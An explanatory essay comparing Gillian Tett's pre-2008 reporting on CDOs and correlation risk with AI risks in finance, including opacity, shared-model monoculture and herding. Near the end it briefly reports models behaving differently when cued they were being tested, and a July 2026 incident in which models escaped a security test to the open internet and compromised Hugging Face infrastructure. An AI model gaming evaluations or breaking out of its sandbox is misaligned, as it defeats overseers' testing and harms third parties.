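# Gillian Tett on parallels between the 2008 financial crisis and AI risk

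## What Tett reported about credit markets before 2008

Gillian Tett is a British journalist who covered complex credit products for the Financial Times (FT) before the 2008 financial crisis and has since written about the risks of artificial intelligence. Before covering finance, she earned a Cambridge doctorate in anthropology, studying marriage and identity in a village in Soviet Tajikistan. She moved to the FT's capital markets team in 2005. She is now Provost of King's College, Cambridge, and still writes a column for the FT.

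The crisis began with American home loans to people with poor credit records, known as subprime mortgages, and by the autumn of 2008 it had brought some of the world's largest banks and insurers close to collapse. The bad loans did so much damage because the losses piled up in a few places where hardly anyone was looking, even though banks had spent a decade building instruments meant to spread such losses thinly across the world. The episode is worth comparing with AI because of how this happened.

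### From one loan to a CDO

A bank can use a credit derivative to keep a loan but transfer the risk that the borrower will not repay. The bank pays a regular fee to a seller of protection, who covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Tett described an early case in *The dream machine* (2006), a long article for the FT's magazine. In the mid-1990s, the American bank J.P. Morgan held many European government bonds, and its London office found an investor who agreed, for a fee, to compensate the bank if any one of three of those bonds defaulted.

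A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same for a whole pool of debts. Armstrong and Kiff's *Understanding the Benefits and Risks of Synthetic Collateralized Debt Obligations* gives it three defining features: somebody pools the assets, issues layers of debt (tranches) with different levels of risk against the pool, and separates the pool's credit risk from that of the firm that supplied the assets. Losses fall on the junior tranche first and the senior tranche last, so junior investors earn the most and senior investors the least. Bankers call a CDO "synthetic" when its pool contains credit derivatives instead of loans or bonds.

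J.P. Morgan's Bistro deal (Broad Index Secured Trust Offering) of December 1997 set the pattern for later deals. The bank had lent $9.7 billion to 307 companies and wanted to shed the risk without selling the loans. It passed the default risk to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only on paper. The vehicle sold notes to investors, whose money would cover the losses if the companies failed to pay. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who reviewed Tett's book in the *London Review of Books* (2009), the junior notes paid 3.75 percentage points a year above Libor and the senior notes paid 0.6 points above it. Libor was the average rate at which leading banks reported that they could borrow from one another. Moody's, one of the three big credit rating agencies, gave the senior notes its highest grade, Aaa, which neither Italy nor Japan held when MacKenzie was writing.

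Bistro's notes covered unusually little of the pool, $700 million or about 7%. J.P. Morgan at first kept the risk on the other $9 billion because it reasoned that losses would never reach it. According to Tett's *Fool's Gold* (2009), Moody's expected 0.82% of the companies to default in a year, and the $700 million would have run out only if about a tenth of the pool defaulted. Regulators were less confident, and wanted the bank to insure the remainder before they would let it hold less capital against the loans. So the team named the remainder "super-senior", to mark it as safer even than the Aaa notes beneath it, and took it to the insurer American International Group (AIG). AIG charged 0.02 cents a year for each dollar insured, which by MacKenzie's figures came to $1.8 million a year for insuring some $9 billion of loans.

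US regulators soon decided that banks could keep super-senior risk after all, provided they held a fifth of the usual capital against it. J.P. Morgan stopped insuring that risk for a while. By then the bank was also arranging such deals for clients, and it usually took the super-senior layer onto its own books. By 1999 the pipeline of future deals was approaching $100 billion. Bill Demchak, one of the team's leaders, thought an amount that large called for caution whatever the models implied, so he started buying insurance again, although the price had risen more than fivefold.

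### Why everything hung on correlation

Demchak worried about default correlation, the degree to which borrowers default together rather than independently. Tett compares the problem to guessing how many apples in a bag will rot. Watching single apples for weeks gives a fair idea of how often one goes bad, but very little idea of whether a bad apple spoils the others around it.

An illustration of the writer's own, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on this. Take a pool of 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default and nothing recovered afterwards, and a senior tranche that loses money only after more than 15 defaults. If the loans default independently, the number of defaults follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of 16 or more is

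Σ (from k = 16 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k) ≈ 0.00004,

or about 4 in 100,000. Now suppose that the loans share an economy. There is a 10% chance of a bad year, in which each loan has a 32% chance of default, and in any other year the chance is 2%. The average has not moved, since 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. Yet in a bad year 16 or more defaults are almost certain, so the senior tranche now loses money with a probability of about 1 in 10. That is some 2,700 times as likely as before. In a typical bad year, with 32 defaults, the junior investors lose everything and the senior investors lose 17 of their 85 loans, a fifth of their money. Anyone who checked only the average default rate would see no difference between the two pools.

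For company loans, the people building CDOs had some grounds for their guess. The rating agencies kept large databases of corporate defaults. Analysts could also use how closely companies' share prices moved together to estimate how closely their asset values did. They expressed this as a number from 0, meaning no connection, to 1, meaning the values moved exactly together. MacKenzie reports that 0.3 was a common figure, and that the rating agency Standard & Poor's initially assumed it for firms in the same industry. At that level, losses on a super-senior tranche were almost inconceivable.

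### Mortgages

In 1999 a German bank, Bayerische Landesbank, asked J.P. Morgan to apply the Bistro structure to $14 billion of American debt, mostly mortgages. Terri Duhon, who ran the deal, found very little data. Bistro's investors had known the names of all 307 companies, many of which had decades of accounts, but banks that sold bundles of mortgages almost never revealed who the borrowers were. The United States had also not seen a nationwide fall in house prices since the 1930s, so the available records covered regional slumps at most, and nobody could tell from them how mortgages would perform in a national one. Krishna Varikooty, a quantitative analyst on the team, concluded that there was no way to confidently estimate the correlation between defaults. The team went ahead with a larger cushion against losses than usual, did one more large mortgage deal, worth $10 billion, and then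 largely left the business.

Other banks stayed in it, and from about 2002 they bought large quantities of the riskier tranches of mortgage-backed securities and repackaged them as CDOs. MacKenzie points out that hardly any of these securities had defaulted, so there were too few defaults to search for signs of clustering. Trading prices were little help either, because most investors held the securities to maturity. Standard & Poor's used 0.3 here too. That was not careless given the evidence at the time, since its own statistics suggested a lower figure. One specialist told MacKenzie that a baseline of 0.5 would have made many of these CDOs much less attractive, and perhaps not worth building.

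A former auditor gave MacKenzie the best clue to what was wrong. While checking the statistical tables for one mortgage-backed security, the auditor had opened another security's loan file by mistake, and the figures matched almost perfectly. Each security held mortgages from all over the country, which protected it against a slump in any one city but also made the securities all alike. A national fall in house prices would hit them all at once. A CDO built from a hundred such securities was therefore close to a single bet, and its super-senior tranche could lose money along with the others.

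In *An Anthropologist on Wall Street*, adapted by Martha Poon, Tett recalls that bankers justified CDOs as a step towards perfect markets in which every risk would trade at its proper price. By 2005 or 2006, the products were so complicated that they hardly traded at all. Banks and hedge funds were supposed to value their holdings at current market prices, but the CDOs had none, so the firms used models to estimate their value. A mistaken assumption could therefore remain in the accounts for years because there were no sale prices to expose it.

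Meanwhile, super-senior risk was building up at big banks and AIG. It paid too little to interest most outside investors (by 2005 as little as 0.15 percentage points above Libor), but a big bank that could borrow at Libor could buy it in bulk and book the difference as profit. Many banks kept their own super-senior tranches, and some also bought tranches from other banks. AIG insured $560 billion of them, and by June 2009 its rescue had cost the US taxpayer $173 billion. After the crash, Tett pointed to the long list of banks that had bought their protection from AIG. The Council on Foreign Relations summarized her point in *Concentrations of risk, plagued with deadly correlations*, writing that risk regulators believed was spread among many strong institutions had ended up in a single weak one.

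### The argument of Fool's Gold

*Fool's Gold* tells this history through the people who built Bistro, and partly defends them. Tett argues that the J.P. Morgan team invented a useful tool, saw where it stopped being reliable and mostly stopped there, while rivals used it in a market for which nobody had the necessary data. Most of the bankers she met believed they were making the system safer and had little incentive to question that belief, so she does not blame the disaster on wickedness. She still concluded, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *JP Morgan's Tribal Warriors*, that the costs of financial innovation outweigh its benefits and that banking should go back to being a utility.

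MacKenzie, who had interviewed many of the same people, called Tett's book "by far the most insightful of the first wave" on the crisis and largely shared its verdict on J.P. Morgan, whose solvency was never in doubt. He suggested that the main fault arose from combining the work of corporate credit specialists and mortgage specialists, who worked in separate departments, used different mathematics, and later blamed each other for what they had made together. He offered this only as a hypothesis, because some of the same slackness had appeared in CDOs of company loans, which did not combine the two specialties.

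Others found Tett too kind to the bankers. Shalizi, in *The Tragedy of Getting What You Want*, strongly recommends the book but observes that she sympathises with her informants. Barrett, in *J.P. Morgan's bankers invented dangerous ways of dispersing risk*, thinks it entirely foreseeable that people who announced the defeat of risk would have reckless imitators, and says that the bankers' later shock "rings hollow". Barrett has a point, since much of the favourable account rests on what the participants remembered afterwards, and Tett herself reports that the same team lobbied regulators for lower capital requirements and brought AIG into the super-senior business. The bank's restraint over mortgages is harder to dismiss, because J.P. Morgan gave up a profitable line of work over an analyst's doubts, years before it was clear that this was wise.

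### What the warnings said

Before 2005 Tett worked on Lex, the FT's column of short anonymous comments on finance, where she wrote her first warning, which she calls the "iceberg memo". She told the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane about it in his *Gillian Tett Interview* (2024). In the memo she argued that the paper covered shares and currencies, the visible tip of finance, and ignored the debt and derivatives below the water, which earned most of the revenue in the City of London. The memo helped her get the capital markets job, so it dates from 2005 at the latest. By her description, it was a complaint about coverage and contained no forecast. She began learning about capital markets soon afterwards, at a bankers' conference in Nice.

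Tett told Macfarlane that by late 2005 she was convinced a crisis was coming, that she lost her nerve in 2006 when markets only grew wilder, and that she recovered it a couple of months later. Her published articles are more guarded. *The dream machine*, from March 2006, gives the bankers' argument that spreading loan risk among many investors makes the system more resilient. It then gives the objection that the market had grown too fast for anyone to be sure where the risk had gone, whether investors had read the small print, or what chain reaction large losses might set off. The article closes by predicting that imitators will erode profits, as they always do, but it does not close by predicting a crash.

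The strongest warnings came in January 2007. Naked Capitalism, in *Rising Tide of Liquidity* (2007), quoted at length an FT commentary of 15 January, which a later post on the same blog, *The Rising Tide of Liquidity Part 3* (2007), credits to Tett. The commentary reported policymakers' fear that dangerous concentrations of credit risk could build up unseen, and noted that banks seemed to be buying back through their investment arms the kind of risk they were selling, which is very nearly what happened. Four days later, in *The unease bubbling in today's brave new financial world* (2007), Tett printed an anonymous banker's calculation. A hedge fund borrows to double its money, some of which comes from funds that have already trebled theirs by borrowing, and then buys CDO tranches with ninefold leverage built in. Multiplied together, these layers mean that each euro of real capital supports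 about 54 euros of CDO, so a 2% fall in price wipes out that capital. Tett also printed a J.P. Morgan analyst's defence of CDOs and added, "Let us hope so."

The articles were less accurate on particulars. The main example in the 15 January commentary was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north-east of England. The commentary suggested that selling its mortgages on as bonds might be making the lender "less vulnerable to future economic shocks". In September 2007 Northern Rock suffered the first run on a British bank in well over a century, because the markets that bought its bonds had closed. The commentary had accurately described this dependence on the markets but had mostly counted it as a strength. According to a summary of Tett's May column on the blog budfox, *Why collateralised debt obligations matter* (2007), she mentioned rumours of subprime losses, which were the source of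 that summer's shock, but looked for the tipping point in a sudden collapse of demand for the risky company loans behind private-equity buy-outs.

In June 2007, *Unpacking the Risks in the CDO Market*, by Salmon, criticized an article by Tett and her colleague Saskia Scholtes for conflating four separate dangers: defaults by homeowners, defaults on CDO tranches, forced sales at poor prices, and a general contraction in credit. Salmon granted that each could in theory lead to the next, but doubted that they would, and saw cause for concern but not panic. Separating the dangers was analytically fair, but within months they were making one another worse.

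Tett's early articles identified the weak points in credit markets well before most of the press took an interest: hidden leverage, risk that nobody could trace, and banks quietly taking back what they had sold. An online biography once cast doubt on whether these articles existed, as Macfarlane mentioned to her, but they do. They do not give a date, name the firms that would fail or suggest the scale of the losses, and before the summer of 2007 they present a crash as a possibility that serious people worried about. She was not quite alone. In 2005, the European Central Bank (ECB) pointed to challenges for financial stability from CDOs, and The Wall Street Journal profiled the statistician behind the leading correlation model. Most of the alarm in Tett's columns came from regulators and bankers, many of whom would speak only anonymously. She told Macfarlane that her paper had been covering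 the market from a basement next to the bins. She added persistence and a readiness to treat that market as front-page news.

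## Opaque systems and dependence on the same few models

People who compare AI with the 2008 crisis can mean different things. Some point out that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and that their lenders will lose money if the revenue does not come. Others worry that banks and funds that use similar AI models to lend and trade could all go wrong at once. A looser comparison likens AI itself to the CDO, a clever invention that spread faster than people's understanding of it. Any of these comparisons could be right even if the others are wrong. Lenders could lose heavily on data centres even if the models work perfectly, and a faulty model could disrupt the mortgage market of a country with no data-centre debt.

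According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. The big technology companies also had more than $3 trillion of future leases, guarantees and contract commitments, which do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. The Bank of England warned that joint ventures and special purpose vehicles can obscure who bears the risk, a concern that echoes Bistro. The Fed, however, compared the boom with the broadband buildout of around 2000. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but they published in January, before most of the year's borrowing, and cautioned that debt does not disappear when companies move it out of sight. Tett's April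 2023 column on AI in finance does not discuss any of this.

### Tett's column

The column, which The Irish Times reprinted from the FT, is about AI in finance. Tett opened with "Fedspeak", the guarded language of central bankers, which traders search for hints about interest rates. Economists at the Richmond Fed had asked ChatGPT to classify sentences from Fed statements, and it did better than the tools many traders were using. The economists still wanted a human to supervise it. Tett expected financiers to rush ahead anyway, and turned to an older paper to explain what might follow.

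That paper is *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey. Gensler was teaching at MIT when he wrote it with Bailey, his research assistant, and by 2023 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets. The paper is about deep learning, the broader technique of training large neural networks to find patterns in data, but Tett presents it as a paper about generative AI, which produces text and images. The distinction still matters, since Gensler estimated in EconoFact's *On AI in Finance* (2026) that 80 or 90% of the AI in finance was still the older, pattern-finding sort, which firms use to price a loan or pick a trade.

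Tett takes three risks from the paper: opacity, concentration in a few suppliers, and regulatory gaps, meaning that regulators may not understand AI or know who is responsible for overseeing it. Gensler told her that all three were getting worse. She closes by presenting the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and recent flash crashes, in which prices plunge and recover within minutes, as a small foretaste of what is coming. These examples are better evidence about the speed of digital panics than about AI, since depositors with phones and fairly simple trading programs can cause them.

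Tett does not mention CDOs or the 2008 crisis in the column, though readers of *Fool's Gold* may notice a resemblance.

### Why nobody can explain the answer

Even the creators of AI tools can't fully explain them, although Tett calls the tools "utterly mysterious to everyone except their creators". In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. The developers of a neural network choose its general design and training procedure, and the training then sets the numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Gensler compares this to school algebra, where the equation of a line has one multiplier and one constant. The largest language models have more than a trillion parameters. Developers can see every parameter and still be unable to explain why a model turned down a particular borrower.

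Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes Gensler and Bailey on why a bank would use a model it can't explain: "if deep learning predictions were explainable, they wouldn't be used in the first place." The model is valuable because it finds patterns that people had missed. Where people can easily follow the reasoning, a simpler method will usually do.

Gensler's favourite example is a British study which found that people who buy frozen pizza are worse credit risks. That pattern may reflect how people handle money, but it may also be a stand-in for ethnicity, which lenders must not use, or an accident of the years the data came from. A lender could investigate one such pattern, but a neural network may combine thousands of them in ways that nobody can separate. The lender then cannot tell which patterns will hold in a recession, and may not discover the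 weakness until the loans go bad. Gensler and Bailey feared that this would make it harder for "developers, boardroom executives, and regulators to anticipate model vulnerabilities".

Tett mentioned one remedy, a proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that AI companies disclose their internal guidelines in a standard form. She thought it was sensible but unlikely to happen soon, and doubted that many investors or regulators would understand the disclosures.

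### When every bank uses the same model

An opaque model at one bank is mainly that bank's problem, but Tett expected a couple of companies, along with one or two rivals in China, to dominate generative AI, and many financial services to rely on what they built. In such a monoculture, a bug in a shared model could affect every service that depends on it. Even without a bug, firms whose models respond to the same news in the same way could all sell the same asset, and the falling price could then prompt them to sell more. Tett notes that Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, had warned of such self-reinforcing swings.

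This can happen even when firms use different models. *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, Vereckey's summary of the 2020 paper, quotes Gensler and Bailey's view that models built on the same datasets "are likely to generate highly correlated predictions". For example, ten banks could each train a model on the same credit records and end up with very similar models.

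Gensler gave Tett the example of a mortgage market in which every lender depends on one "base layer" that turns out to be faulty. He did not elaborate, but suppose the base model overrates borrowers in one trade because its data cover only good years for that trade. Each lender adapts the model to its own customers but keeps the flaw. Ordinarily some lenders would turn these borrowers away and survive when the others failed, but here they all lend. When the trade slumps, the lenders discover the error and all correct it in the same month, so anyone who resembles these borrowers can no longer get credit. House prices then fall where the borrowers live, and sound loans there start to look bad too.

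An example of the writer's own, with invented numbers, shows how much sharing changes the odds. Ten banks each run a separate model, each model fails on 1% of days, and the failures are independent. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is

0.01^10 = 10^−20,

or one day in a hundred billion billion. Even three or more fail together on only about one day in 8,800, roughly once in 35 years of trading. Now give all ten banks one model that fails on 1% of days. All ten fail together on 1% of days, which is two or three times a year. No single bank would notice the change from its own records, because its model fails exactly as often as before. The arrangement even has something to recommend it, since the share of days on which any bank has trouble falls from nearly 10% to 1%.

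Real banks would adapt a shared base, so they would fall somewhere between these extremes. But even a little sharing makes joint failure much more likely. If each model still fails on 1% of days, and only a tenth of those failures come from the base, all ten banks' models fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once in four years. Default correlation similarly made losses on the senior tranches of CDOs much more likely.

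It is uncertain how close finance is to such a monoculture. In 2026 Gensler still expected one or two dominant language models in each of the United States and China, and thought that one of them would be at the core of a financial crisis, maybe in the 2030s. Competition may prove him wrong. The Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, points to cheap Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in mid-2026, that came close to the best Western ones. Where many suppliers compete, customers of a failing model can switch to another, but switching takes time and preparation. Brunnermeier wants central banks to test whether lenders could cope if a widely used model failed or its supplier suddenly withdrew it.

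### How far a neural network resembles a CDO

Gensler and Bailey themselves drew a link to CDOs. According to Vereckey, they cited the financial sector's excessive reliance on three rating agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, as an example of how models can create systemic risk. The comparison illustrates dependence well, because when an agency's assumption about correlation was wrong, every investor who trusted the rating was wrong too.

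The parallel is weaker for opacity. A CDO is a contract with rules for who gets paid, so a patient analyst with the full list of loans and the documents could compute what each tranche would receive under any pattern of defaults. Investors in mortgage CDOs seldom had the list, and nobody had good evidence of how the loans would behave together in a national slump. Better disclosure would have solved the first problem and might have exposed how similar the underlying securities were. Disclosure helps much less with a neural network. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes all its parameters, and still be unable to tell from the parameters what the model will do next.

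AI is, however, easier to test than the mortgage market was. A bank can run a million invented loan applications through a model, changing one detail at a time, and compare the answers. Nobody could make house prices fall to see what would happen to the super-senior tranches. Still, testers only find what they think to look for, and Brunnermeier cites experiments in which some models behaved differently when given cues that they were being tested.

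Unlike CDOs, AI agents can also act on their own, so a bank that delegates trading to one takes on a kind of risk that CDO holders did not have. Brunnermeier recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which its models exploited an unknown software flaw during a security test, reached the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test.

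### Asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier wrote his paper for the central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole in August 2026, and its main idea helps separate the two kinds of opacity. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing and the buyer does not. The buyer would understand the problem if told. Under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, being told is not enough, because one party acts on a picture of the world that the other cannot translate into familiar concepts.

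He defines understanding relative to a question. A person understands something if no further correct detail would change their answer by more than the question allows. Let M be the person's picture of the world, M′ any correct refinement of it, i a change in circumstances, and a(M, i) the answer that the picture gives. Understanding then requires

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every change i that the question covers, where ε is the tolerated error. Understanding is asymmetric when one party can predict the other's responses in this sense and the other cannot do so in return. AI may gain that advantage over people because developers train language models on an enormous amount of what people have written about themselves.

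By this definition, hardly anybody understood mortgage CDOs in 2006. One more correct detail, that each security held much the same national mix of mortgages, would have overturned the estimate of how safe the super-senior tranche was. But that ignorance was fairly mutual, and the banks that built the products kept much of the risk. Brunnermeier worries about one-sided ignorance, in which AI agents can anticipate traders and central bankers but not the other way around.

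Brunnermeier illustrates the problem with a 2016 game of Go in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators thought the program's thirty-seventh move was a mistake and only later saw how strong it was. In a market, people who are similarly puzzled by an AI system's moves might do real damage by standing aside. A trader who buys during a sharp fall helps to stop it, but usually wants to know first why the price is falling. If the reason lies inside other firms' AI systems, the trader may wait, and the fall continues. Brunnermeier therefore suggests separate trading venues for people and for fast AI systems, so that one can keep working if the other breaks. He presents all this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

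Research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, gives some reason to think the gap can narrow. Brunnermeier cites Templeton and colleagues, who in 2024 found internal patterns in a large model, called features, that correspond to things people have words for. He does not think such methods can yet reliably explain what caused a complex decision. A model's own step-by-step explanation does not settle the matter either, because it is also output and may not match the computation behind the answer.

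His definition allows for more progress than his scenario suggests. Since understanding is relative to a question, a lender can learn whether an applicant's postcode drove a refusal without understanding the rest of the model. Brunnermeier also points out that people used aspirin safely for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, which was possible because its effects were stable and the drug did not adapt to its users. Partial knowledge helps much less with questions about conditions that nobody has seen yet, which were the questions the CDO models got wrong.

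### Whether AI makes herding worse

None of this is entirely new, as Gensler's critics point out and he partly accepts. Reg Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler* reports that he cited herding in subprime mortgages, dot-com shares and the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, all of which happened without AI. The CDO market is a good example of a monoculture without neural networks, because many different deals could rely on the same correlation figure.

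The Financial Times' *How to prevent AI from provoking the next financial crisis* replies that a handful of very powerful technology companies, which face no strict financial oversight, make the models, and that outsiders struggle to find out what data the models rely on. This is a fair argument that an old kind of crisis could involve more firms at once and be harder to see coming, but it doesn't show that AI introduces a new kind.

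Whether AI systems will herd seems to depend on how they work. *Ex Machina*, a working paper, simulates a mutual fund whose investors are AI agents, each with more reason to withdraw if the others do. Agents that learned by trial and error coordinated with one another and tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile. Agents that ran on language models followed theory more closely, but their differing beliefs weakened their coordination. These results come only from simulations, but they are evidence against the assumption that firms using language models must all move together.

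Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that the same AI systems can calm markets or badly destabilise them, depending on the size of the shock. After a small shock, a well-informed system can detect that a price has fallen too far and buy, which cushions the fall. After a large one, each firm's best move depends on what the others will do. If the others are about to sell, a firm loses less by selling first, and fast systems using the same data can all arrive at that strategy almost at once. The VoxEU column *AI financial crises* estimates that stress that once took days or weeks to unfold could now take minutes or hours. On this account, AI would remove many of the small disturbances that show people where a market is weak. A long calm period would then be poor evidence of safety, as it was for super-senior tranches before 2007.

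## Experts who police themselves under pressure to compete

The people who built and sold mortgage CDOs were best placed to spot their weakness, but few did. Tett begins her explanation of why with the annual meeting of the European Securitisation Forum in Nice, which she attended in the spring of 2005, a few weeks after she began covering capital markets.

### The conference in Nice

In a darkened lecture theatre, bankers who turned debts into securities gave slide presentations full of terms such as "delta hedging" and "CDO squared". Tett wrote the following year that they might as well have been discussing nuclear physics. But she recognised the kind of occasion, and in the account that Poon adapted, she compares it to the weddings she had studied in Tajikistan. People came from all over, went through formal rituals, chatted on the sidelines and built up a network of ties.

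The bankers' private language made them feel that they alone had mastered the subject, and it protected them from awkward questions. Someone who has never heard of an "attachment point" (the level of losses at which a tranche starts to lose money) is unlikely to ask whether it is too low.

They also shared a story, which Tett calls the gospel of the CDO tribe. In this story, banks used to keep the loans they made, so lenders failed when property slumped, as in the American savings and loan crisis. Bankers then found a way to spread the risk, which, according to the story, made the whole system safer. Bankers who believed this thought each new deal did some good, and they regretted that outsiders didn't understand.

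In the first couple of days, the speakers almost never mentioned the borrowers who had to repay the loans. This showed a lack of sympathy, and it also made a risk easier to overlook. Anyone who pictures households with jobs and mortgages may wonder what would happen if many of them got into trouble at once, and the safety of the super-senior tranches depended on the answer.

Few bankers had much incentive to challenge this. They were busy, and they worked in silos, unaware of what other groups knew. Promotion made the problem worse, as Tett told Caliskan (2022) in *Great tragedy of anthropology*, because people reach the top by concentrating hard on one thing and then find themselves surrounded by colleagues who see the world as they do.

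This account is persuasive, but Tett's own 2006 article complicates it. One panel at Nice discussed whether investors understood the risks of CDOs, and concluded "not always". The banker sitting next to her grumbled that journalists kept writing about derivatives blowing up the world. So the specialists had heard the main objections, but they seem to have attributed them to other people's confusion, which their shared story would lead them to expect.

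Tett doesn't think any of this was a plot, and she thinks only a minority of the bankers were greedy, mad or evil. That fits poorly with the British subtitle of *Fool's Gold*, which blames "unrestrained greed" for spoiling a dream and causing a catastrophe. The American subtitle blames, more narrowly, "Wall Street greed" and attributes the dream to a small tribe at J.P. Morgan. In both, greed spoils something that already existed, which is roughly the book's story, but a reader who saw only the cover would expect the book to blame more of the bankers than it does.

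The subtitle fits the argument better if "greed" means the attraction of pay and profit for people who thought they were doing no harm. In the London Review of Books, MacKenzie gives the example of super-senior tranches, whose margins were so thin that traders had to buy huge amounts to earn a really big bonus, and did. But Tett's charitable view applies only to the bankers she met, not to everyone in the chain. The mortgage specialists MacKenzie spoke to were hardly surprised by the fraud in American home lending, which they said had always existed on a smaller scale.

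### What restraint cost a bank

Even a careful bank felt pressure to compete. Peter Hancock, who ran J.P. Morgan's derivatives team in the 1990s, told Tett that financial inventions have no patent protection. Rivals had copied the team's earlier products and undercut its prices, so it looked for something new and came up with credit derivatives. When earnings from the first Bistro deals declined too, Demchak asked the team to try other kinds of debt, which led it to mortgages.

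J.P. Morgan largely stopped there, but its rivals did not. According to the extract from *Fool's Gold* that Martin reposted, Duhon heard that other banks were doing mortgage deals and wondered whether they had found a better way to estimate correlation. She could not tell whether they had solved the problem or ignored it, because the market was unregulated and the details of deals were not available.

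Shalizi explains that competition punishes caution. Banks compete for investors' money by offering returns, and borrowing and gambling raise returns for as long as the bets pay off. A prudent bank earns less, and it can't easily prove that it is prudent rather than timid or incompetent. On Shalizi's reading of Tett, J.P. Morgan's shareholders would probably have forced it to join in if the boom had lasted a little longer.

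Competition also drove out people who used to check the risks. According to Mark Adelson and David Jacob, two industry observers MacKenzie cites, specialist insurers used to guarantee the riskier tranches of mortgage securities, or canny investors bought them. Both groups studied the loans and demanded a good return. They were displaced by the builders of CDOs, who meant to pass the risk on and so worried less about the loans and accepted lower returns.

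The best-known evidence of competitive pressure is a remark that Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, made to the FT in July 2007. He said that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it played "you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing. Popik gives the full wording in *We have to dance until the music stops*.

However, a report quoted by Naked Capitalism (2010) shows that Prince was talking about loans for private-equity buyouts, not mortgages. He had to explain the remark to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, whose vice chairman compared him to a lemming. The remark is strong evidence about buyout lending, because Prince could see the danger and stayed in the market anyway.

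Citigroup took on its mortgage risk differently. According to HousingWire, Prince did not know how much of it his own investment bankers were adding. He told the commission that $40 billion of AAA-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention". In October 2007 the bank reported a 57% fall in quarterly profit, and a month later Prince lost his job after $11 billion of new write-downs, according to CNNMoney. Prince could see the risk Citigroup took on by following its rivals, but a silo and a high rating hid the mortgage risk from him.

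### What Tett says about technologists

In her column *Political risk stalks booming Silicon Valley* (2017), Tett agreed with a warning from Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, that technology firms were mistaking their economic power for political support. She recalled that a decade earlier Wall Street's leaders had also been rich, full of hubris and sure that innovation was improving the world, and that the banking crisis then turned the public against them. But she wrote, "There is nothing like the 2008 crisis looming for tech right now." She listed the dangers as job losses, low tax bills, privacy and extremist propaganda, and thought the remedy most likely to work was for the companies to pay more tax.

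Her book *Anthro-Vision* (2021) is about how anthropology can help people notice what they overlook out of habit. In it she calls for a second kind of AI, "anthropology intelligence", alongside artificial intelligence. She explained why in the World Economic Forum interview *What’s the best way to tackle COVID and climate change*. AI looks for correlations in records of what people have said and done, so it misses what they leave unsaid, can mistake a correlation for a cause, and goes wrong when the future stops resembling the past, as the mortgage models did.

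In the same interview, Tett came closest to comparing the makers of CDOs with the makers of AI. She said that the technology sector had developed a similar pattern of tribalism, groupthink and tunnel vision. She thought the world was ignoring many of the issues around AI because technical knowledge was "once again" in the hands of "a tiny group of elite technocrats" whose work everyone else dismissed as geeky and dull. In *Anthro-Vision*, a podcast from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, she borrowed the phrase "model-based moral disengagement" from Daniel Beunza, an anthropologist of finance. It describes people who watch their models so closely that they lose sight of how the models affect others, like walkers in a dark wood who stare at a compass and don't notice that they are tripping other people up. She thought people in the technology sector also needed to look up.

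Part of this has dated, since few people would call AI dull in 2026 and its makers have no trouble getting attention. The worry about tunnel vision has held up better, and Tett returned to it in a May 2026 column, *Humans still matter more than AI in finance*. A New York financier told her that his summer interns, the first who had grown up with AI, seemed brilliant until senior colleagues probed their ideas and found them shallow. His firm now wants more humanities students. The column is about firms that use AI rather than those that build it.

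Tett does not argue in any of these columns or interviews that competition pushes AI laboratories to neglect safety, as it pushed banks into mortgage CDOs. Others have come closer to saying so. Beckett (2018), a media scholar at the London School of Economics, asked whether the digital giants were repeating the bankers' mistakes, though he called his own analogy "rather clumsy". He was struck that the companies wanted to repair any harm according to their own principles. He also quoted the banker Ana Botín of Santander, who offered Silicon Valley a list of her industry's faults before the crisis: groupthink, short-termism, complexity, hubris, and a failure to see what its collapse would do to everyone else. Both were writing mainly about social media and online platforms.

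### When the experts raise the alarm

Unlike the bankers in Nice, many of the people who build AI say in public that their work is dangerous. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

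AI researchers also have a hopeful story about their work, but theirs includes the danger. Jasmine Sun, who has asked many of them why they do this work, told 80,000 Hours that it is not unusual for them to put the chance of AI killing everybody at around 10%. In her experience, they more commonly believe that the risks are real but that AI, if it goes right, will end disease and make the world better than it has ever been. Unlike the bankers who thought CDOs made the system safer, these researchers have a reason to slow down, but most carry on.

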